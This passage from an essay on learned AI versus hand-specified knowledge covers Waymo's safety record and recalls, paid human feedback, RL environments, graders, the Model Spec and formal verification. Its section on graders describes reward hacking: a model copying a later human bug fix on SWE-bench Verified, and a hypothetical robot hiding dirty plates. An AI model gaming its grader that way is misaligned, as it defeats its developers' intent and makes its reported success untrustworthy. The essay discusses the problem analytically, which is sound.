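| Date | Change in where Waymo's public service may drive |
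|---|---|
| 2020 | Phoenix |
| 2022 | San Francisco added |
| 2023 | Los Angeles added |
| 2024 | Limited operation in Austin |
| November 2025 | Freeways added in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| April 2026 | Faster roads excluded at times and places with a high risk of flooding |
| May 2026 | Freeways suspended |
| From June 25, 2026 | Freeways gradually restored |
| August 2026 | Californian service area expanded across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego |
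| November 2026 | Freeways suspended again |

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the service covered 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026, five of which had freeway rides before the suspension. Freeways took so long because errors at high speed do more damage. When freeway rides launched, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* (Baron) quoted Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

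A written domain can exclude snow or a whole class of road, but a car that sets off within its permitted conditions may still meet a burst water main on the way. The car must then detect the problem and respond sensibly, so the domain reduces the variety that the learned system must handle but does not eliminate surprises.

### The crash record

Waymo's cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to an analysis by Waymo that Fortune reported in November 2026. Waymo counts crashes in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault, using the reports it has to file with NHTSA. It compares them with police crash records for passenger cars in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most.

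Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. The human rate is adjusted upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower, which is still a large difference. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed journal paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, makes a similar comparison. Waymo also publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation.

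IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, its researchers counted 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied a lot between cities. Waymo had 71% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

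The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars probably spend more of their time on slow streets than human drivers do. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Beating that average is the right test of whether the cars make current roads safer, but it doesn't show that they drive better than a sober, attentive person.

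Many of the remaining crashes may be hard for Waymo to prevent. Nearly half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in many of these another vehicle presumably hit the Waymo from behind. When the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the company's most serious crashes in 2025, the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off.

This record is strong evidence against the claim that the world is too complex to learn, at least for city driving. Traffic has most of the features that Landgrebe and Smith think make a system impossible to model, including people who change their behaviour in response to each other. Waymo's model of traffic cannot be complete, but it must be good enough for city driving. However, the figures only describe the conditions in which Waymo has driven. They leave out freeways, and the cities they cover get hardly any snow.

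### How many miles would prove it

Injury crashes are common enough to count, but deaths are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far driverless cars would have to go to prove that they are no deadlier than human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the probability of getting through n miles without one is

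e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than the human one, a company needs to drive so far that a fleet at the human rate would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a death. That requires rn to be about 3, so

n = 3 / (1.09 per 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

Waymo has now driven almost that far. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo didn't cause the crash, but statistics for human drivers also include drivers who weren't at fault. If the crash counts as a fatal one for Waymo, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

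A precise estimate takes much longer. To measure the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe about 96 fatal crashes. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet that covered five million miles a week would need 34 years to drive that far.

The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. At five million miles a week, even 275 million miles take more than a year, and by then the company will have released many new versions. Evidence from earlier versions still counts after an update, since most updates presumably help, but a good long-run average can hide a new fault, as happened with school buses.

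### Situations that the cars got wrong

Elaine Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. An Uber test car hit her in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. The person who was supposed to supervise the car was watching a television show. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was moving into its path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes while their own system was driving.

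Uber removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions. Drivers know that people cross the road in the wrong place, so this crash shows that a design can leave out a common situation, not that the world contains too many situations to list.

Waymo issued its early recalls after its software mispredicted the movement of a towed vehicle and after one car hit a utility pole. In 2025, the company recalled 1,212 cars after 16 minor collisions with chains, gates and similar obstacles, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. Recalling a driverless car usually means updating its software, and the fleet can stay on the road.

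The school-bus fault came from two parts of Waymo's software that had worked acceptably until one of them changed. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while children might still have been crossing. In November, Waymo changed the software so that staying stopped took priority.

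The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Austin's school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the fault. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it was examining came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

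Floods exposed a different fault in Waymo's cars. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road. It detected that the water might be too deep but only slowed down, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The water swept it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo first narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes, while it worked on a permanent remedy.

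Freeway construction zones have been the hardest problem to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026. Six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that a ramp was closed, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driving on freeways and updated the software to correct both faults and to slow the car down if it might be in a construction zone. It started returning to freeways on June 25.

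Eight more cars entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars were permitted to drive on November 6, but three more entered closed lanes on November 9. Two days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department also cited an incident in which a car had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On November 19, Waymo filed a recall covering 4,488 cars but did not yet have a final remedy.

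None of these construction cases caused a collision or an injury, so they hardly affect the crash statistics. They are still worrying, because a single error at freeway speed could kill a road worker. Outsiders can't tell whether the June update reduced the rate of such errors without knowing the freeway mileage, but it clearly didn't reduce it enough. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco argues that these cars can identify everything on a road and still often fail to understand the context.

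Another recall from the same day supports this. A Waymo had stopped correctly for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and once they had passed, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software hadn't kept the officer's instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. This illustrates Kirsh's point that a robot needs some record of things it can't currently sense. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6.

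Waymo's engineers knew about school buses, floods, road works and police officers long before these failures, and in several cases the car had detected the relevant object. The main difficulty was therefore getting the car to give the right thing priority each time, across all the forms that a closed lane or a flooded road can take, rather than listing the situations. More examples may well solve this, but the repeated recalls show that a developer can believe it has solved such a problem when it hasn't.

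### Simulated disasters and remote helpers

Real driving supplies few examples of the rarest situations. If something happens once in ten million miles, Waymo's whole fleet will have encountered it only about 27 times. Developers therefore also train and test their cars in simulation. Replaying a recording has limited value, because the other cars follow their recorded paths even if the driverless car brakes or swerves. In a closed-loop simulation, the other cars respond to what the driverless car does.

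Waymo (2026) describes a learned simulator, the Waymo World Model, based on a Google DeepMind model trained on a vast collection of videos. It generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect, given a text description, a road layout or a particular action by the car. Engineers can ask for scenes the fleet may never have recorded, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge or an elephant in the road. They can also replay a real drive to simulate what would have happened if the car had not given way. A separate model, the Critic, checks both real and simulated trips for bad driving, and the driving model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties.

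This partly answers Sutton and Javed's objection that people have to decide what goes into a simulation, because the video model supplies details that no engineer specified. But somebody still has to request the unusual event, such as the elephant. A simulator can also mispredict how deep water moves a car or how a frightened driver reacts, and it can't measure how often an event happens on real roads. Simulating a situation also doesn't guarantee that the car will handle it. When Waymo presented the simulator in February 2026, its examples included a flooded street with furniture floating in it, and two months later the car in San Antonio drove into the water.

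When a Waymo car encounters something its software can't interpret, it can send images and a question, such as whether a lane is closed, to a remote human helper. The helper can answer or suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the driving. Waymo says this help has been part of the design from the beginning. The crash record therefore doesn't show how well the software would do without helpers.

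Having people on call to help driverless cars works only if the cars need help at different times. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights over a large area. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a helper to confirm. Waymo later said that a surge of these requests had left cars waiting in the street. If 500 cars each needed a 30-second answer at once and 50 people were on duty, the last car would wait five minutes for its answer. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections with less help.

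## What people still have to specify

Waymo's cars learned to recognize cyclists without anyone writing down what a cyclist looks like, but people still set the limits on where the cars may drive, prompted the simulator for an elephant, and answered queries from cars that were stuck. Language models also depend on a great deal of human work, so learning may have changed what people have to specify rather than removed the need for specification. How much this hinders general AI depends on what people now have to supply and how fast that grows with the number of situations a system may meet.

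### Paying for labels and expert judgment

The simplest thing people have to specify is a label. The researchers who built ImageNet hired almost 50,000 people online to confirm what was in its photographs. Somebody who confirms that a picture shows a Norfolk terrier doesn't have to explain how they can tell.

Language models now need judgments that only specialists can give. Mercor, an American company that hires out experts to AI developers, has over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. They write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer. They earn $111 an hour on average, though PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering civil rights lawyers far more.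 Questions that models can't answer are also getting harder to find. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who does similar work for another company, Surge AI, writes problems that he is sure no model will solve for two years, but ChatGPT answers them in half an hour.

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to a financial document seen by The Information and described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026). Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so they received roughly $400 million in six months, about twice what Cyc cost in four decades.

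Learning from data has not made human knowledge cheap, but developers now pay for something different from what Cyc's staff produced. Cyc's staff had to state general rules and think of the exceptions. A doctor who corrects a diagnosis only has to consider one patient, and training has to find the general pattern. Developers may also be spending much more than they need to, since the sums reflect what they can afford.

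It is unclear whether these costs will keep rising. Mercor's revenue was 70% higher than a year earlier, but OpenAI expected its spending on training data to fall from $500 million in 2026 to $200 million per year later on, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Spending is also a poor measure of quality. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, one contractor said that a client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that took longer, which probably made it harder to give careful answers.

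Robots need a different kind of data. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1, a smaller competitor of Mercor, employs hundreds of people without specialist training to record how they handle objects in their own homes. People still have to demonstrate on camera how to do things like pick up a wet glass, but they don't have to put it into words.

### Building places to practise

For work that takes many steps, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. People have to write the tasks and build the environment where the model practises, such as a copy of a travel website. Barber and Denain got information for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and the companies that sell them these environments.

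Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of the workplace messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of the website copies, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in the following year. A billion dollars would buy between 500,000 and five million tasks at these prices.

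That is a lot of tasks for people to write, but very few compared with the number of situations an office worker's computer could be in, so developers evidently expect models to generalise from them. The spending is also modest next to the cost of computing, which Barber and Denain put at about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development in 2026.

Engineers build these environments for the model to act in, much as they build the steel box of a dishwasher. But the model must later work on real websites, so it may learn the wrong things from a bad copy. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many of the copies on sale are buggy and useless.

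### A grader is a short description of success

Each practice task also needs a grader, which scores the model's attempts. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code or compares its spreadsheet with a correct one, or it may be another language model with a list of criteria, known as a rubric. In every case, somebody has written down what counts as success.

A description of success can be much shorter than instructions for achieving it. A grader for a spreadsheet task needs only the right totals, without instructions for using menus, writing formulas or handling a missing column. Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one, as with school timetables. Reinforcement learning saves people the most writing on such tasks, and developers started with mathematics and programming because answers there are easiest to check.

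The task also has to be the right difficulty. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns nothing if they all get the same score. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has only a 6% chance. Developers therefore have to supply harder tasks as the model improves, but not so hard that it always fails.

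The more serious problem is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the grader's author wanted. Barber and Denain point to a documented case from SWE-bench Verified. Each task uses a software project as it was before somebody fixed a bug, and the grader runs tests that pass only if the bug is gone. But some copies of the projects still contained later versions of the code, and a model looked there for the human programmers' fix. The grader's author wanted the model to work out the fix itself, but the tests would also pass if it copied one.

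A grader for a kitchen robot might check that no dirty plates are in sight. A robot could satisfy it by putting them in the cupboard unwashed. If the grader's author adds a check of the cupboards, the robot could still put the plates in the bin or the neighbour's garden. This is the qualification problem again, made harder by training. McCarthy's rower is unlikely to meet a sea monster, so leaving it out of the description does little harm. But training reinforces whatever gets a high score, so a model that makes millions of attempts is quite likely to find something the author forgot.

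People in the industry told Barber and Denain that making a grader robust takes many rounds of correction, and that resistance to reward hacking is the most important sign of quality. Models had also become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. So the problem can be managed with a lot of work, at least for tasks on a computer.

Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, argues that the quality of the feedback limits what a system can learn more than the size of the model does. A pass-or-fail grader returns a single bit, which doesn't show which line of a failed 500-line program was wrong. Engineers can write graders that give more detailed feedback, but this takes knowledge of the field, so people again have to write some of the structure by hand. Zhao puts tasks like checking a formal proof at the top of a five-level scale, because a computer can verify every output immediately.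 Tasks with noisy feedback, such as recognising images, are two levels lower. It is easy to check whether a plate is broken, but much harder to judge whether a living room is tidy enough for the people who live there.

Rubrics can cover such questions, but someone has to check them. OpenAI describes writing sample answers, having people label them as acceptable or not, and comparing these labels with the rubric's results. When the two disagree, the fault may be in the rubric, in how the grading model interpreted it, or in the human label. The company reviews these cases by hand, so people still decide what the rubric was supposed to mean.

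### From detailed rules to broad values

Developers also write general instructions for how their models should behave. OpenAI has published its version, the Model Spec, since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the spec combines a few hard rules with many defaults, and that users can override only the defaults. Some rules only made up for the limits of earlier models. For example, OpenAI used to tell its models to show their working before answering difficult calculations, but newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

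OpenAI also acknowledged in March that written rules, like a constitution, can't anticipate every case, and that no training process could cover every rare situation that comes up in use. On October 29, 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed most of the detailed style rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it made these changes because models increasingly take actions with real consequences, so they need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

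Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes some of the new examples. In one, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they then ask for a chocolate fondant, the model should ask once whether they mean it, and order it if they say yes. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask. The user is unlikely to have written a rule about cupcakes in advance, so the model has to infer the purpose of the earlier request. In another example, the user wants a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline only makes exceptions for bereaved passengers. The model must not invent a death in the family to get the fee cancelled.

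Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. It still consists of principles and rules of action with an order of priority, and it adds several pages on how to use context. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully follow the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

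Still, OpenAI has been able to drop some rules because its models now understand more of what a short instruction implies. This counts against one form of the argument from complexity, that engineers would have to write a rule for every situation. If they did, the number of rules should grow as models take on more kinds of work.

People would have to specify some things even in a simple world. In March, OpenAI argued that intelligence alone doesn't determine how to trade one value against another, and that people need a public text to debate such choices. Two people in a home with one cupboard could still disagree about whether a robot should tell one of them that the other has been eating the cake. More data about the home wouldn't settle this, so someone has to decide what the robot should do.

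### Proofs about software

A model with good judgment may still make a mistake, and for some uses people want a guarantee. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't. But a proof needs a definite statement to prove, so people still have to describe explicitly what they want guaranteed.

For software, this approach has recently become much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Claude started from existing tests that feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned each test into a mathematical statement, such as "no input up to a certain size can cause a memory error", and then wrote a proof. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes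 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), but nobody had to read them or trust Claude, because a separate program, Rocq, checked each step.

The proofs also uncovered bugs that random testing had missed for years. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. There are about 2^512,000,000 possible files of that size. As with the adder, a proof can cover them all by following the program's structure.

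By comparison, experts took about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. This comparison makes Claude look somewhat better than it should, because the seL4 team proved that the code does everything its specification requires, while most of Anthropic's proofs only rule out certain kinds of failure. For example, an image decoder proven free of memory errors could still turn every photograph into a black square. Anthropic's proofs also cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor, in a simplified model of Linux.

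Google DeepMind has since proved something closer to full correctness. Its researchers verified the code that encrypts messages in the chat app Signal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. AI agents first wrote a formal description of how the processor's instructions, its memory and a running program behave. They then worked with the researchers to draft specifications of what the encryption should do, and produced 5.3 million lines of proof that the machine code meets them. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to review.

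Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to specify how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it, and that designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people use it. AI can help write the specifications. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had Claude write specifications for a set of programming problems, and judged 98.8% of them to be arguably valid. They couldn't prove that the specifications captured what somebody wanted, because a proof can only relate one formal statement to another. The person who wanted the program has to judge that.

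### Guarantees for the physical world

A processor's makers define how it responds to each instruction, so a proof about software can start from an almost exact world model. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed extending such proofs to AI systems that affect the physical world.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to produce a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or that the probability of a violation is below some limit. For a kitchen robot, the specification might be that in any hour, the probability of its arm striking someone hard enough to injure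 them is below one in a million.

Such a guarantee depends heavily on the world model. Let p be the probability of harm according to the model, and d the largest amount by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any event. Then

true probability of harm ≤ p + d.

If p is one in a million but d is one in a thousand, the proof only guarantees that the probability of harm is below about one in a thousand. Making the proof stronger won't help much, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from errors in the model. People have to estimate d by comparing the model with the world, because no proof can establish it.

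Andrew Dickson made this the centre of his objections in a 2024 essay, "Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety". He argued that proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only as far as the model behind them is accurate. Adequate models don't exist for the dangers that worry people most. To prove that a machine will never make a dangerous piece of DNA, for example, somebody would need to predict what any sequence does in a living body and have detailed measurements of the starting conditions. Anyone can recheck a proof about software on their own computer, but a certificate for a physical device is worth little unless somebody keeps inspecting the device. Landgrebe and Smith's argument about complex systems leads to much the same conclusion.

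Supporters of the proposal, including its co-author Nora Ammann, reply that nobody has to model the whole world in full detail, because a model can be cautious instead of accurate. Designers who follow safety standards for industrial machinery already work this way. They assume that any worker may walk straight towards the machine at 1.6 metres a second, and use that one speed for everyone instead of predicting where each worker will go. If the machine takes half a second to stop, it must begin to stop while the person is at least 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for how far they can reach past the sensor.

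The system can also compare its observations with what the model allows, and switch to a simple, safe behaviour when they don't match. A guarantee with a stated probability can be useful even if it isn't absolute, as it is for bridges.

These replies are convincing for narrow properties, but caution can make a robot less useful. A kitchen robot that stopped whenever a toddler came within a metre might never finish the washing-up. It could also follow that rule and still leave a knife on the edge of the worktop, because the rule covers only the arm. Somebody has to think of each further danger and specify it separately. Dickson seems right that nobody can currently prove a household robot safe in general, though the proposal's supporters also seem right that people can prove some of the robot's most important properties. For the rest, developers will have to rely on testing, as Waymo does.

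The largest attempt to carry out the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government. The programme started in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction with a budget of £59 million. The plan was to develop a mathematical language and software for writing world models and specifications, have AI help write the models and find the proofs, and test the results in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. An electricity grid is a sensible choice because engineers built it and already use equations to run it. Success there would be valuable, but it would be little evidence that anyone could do the same for a kitchen. Another of the proposal's co-authors, Clark Barrett, now jointly runs a startup that verifies software, for which exact specifications are easier to get.

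### World models that AI writes

Earlier attempts to describe the world by hand failed partly because turning ordinary knowledge into a formal language took so much skilled labour. Language models can now do some of this work.

In 2023, Lin Guan, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write planning rules from short descriptions in English. The rules gave the preconditions and effects of over 40 actions in three settings, including household robotics. GPT-4 made mistakes, but people could point them out in plain English, and it corrected the rules itself. With the corrected rules, a classical planner solved 48 difficult problems.

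A system can also find some of its mistakes without help. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis described in 2024, writes its world model as a computer program. It tries an action, compares the result with what the program predicted, and has a language model revise the program if the two differ. In simple grid games and simulated household tasks, it needed far less experience than systems that train a neural network from scratch. In a related environment, it could edit its program rather than start again.

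DeepMind's engineers hand-wrote the programs that listed legal moves and worked out their results for AlphaZero. In 2025, Wolfgang Lehrach and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write such programs from a game's rules in English and some recorded play. An ordinary search method then used the program to choose moves. They tested ten games, including four they had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them before. The combination played as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro or better in nine of the ten.

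These methods avoid much of the labour that went into Cyc but keep its main advantage, which is that people can read and correct the resulting rules. The formal description of a processor in the Signal project suggests they can also work on a much larger scale than a board game.

The formal model has to be about something that a computer can observe reliably. In a game, a computer can check whether the program predicted the next position correctly. The household experiments took place in a simulation, which gave the system facts such as "the plate is in the sink". A robot in a real kitchen has to get such facts from camera images, and it can only test rules about facts that its program represents. If its program doesn't represent whether rice is mouldy, the robot may serve mouldy rice and record that dinner went as predicted.
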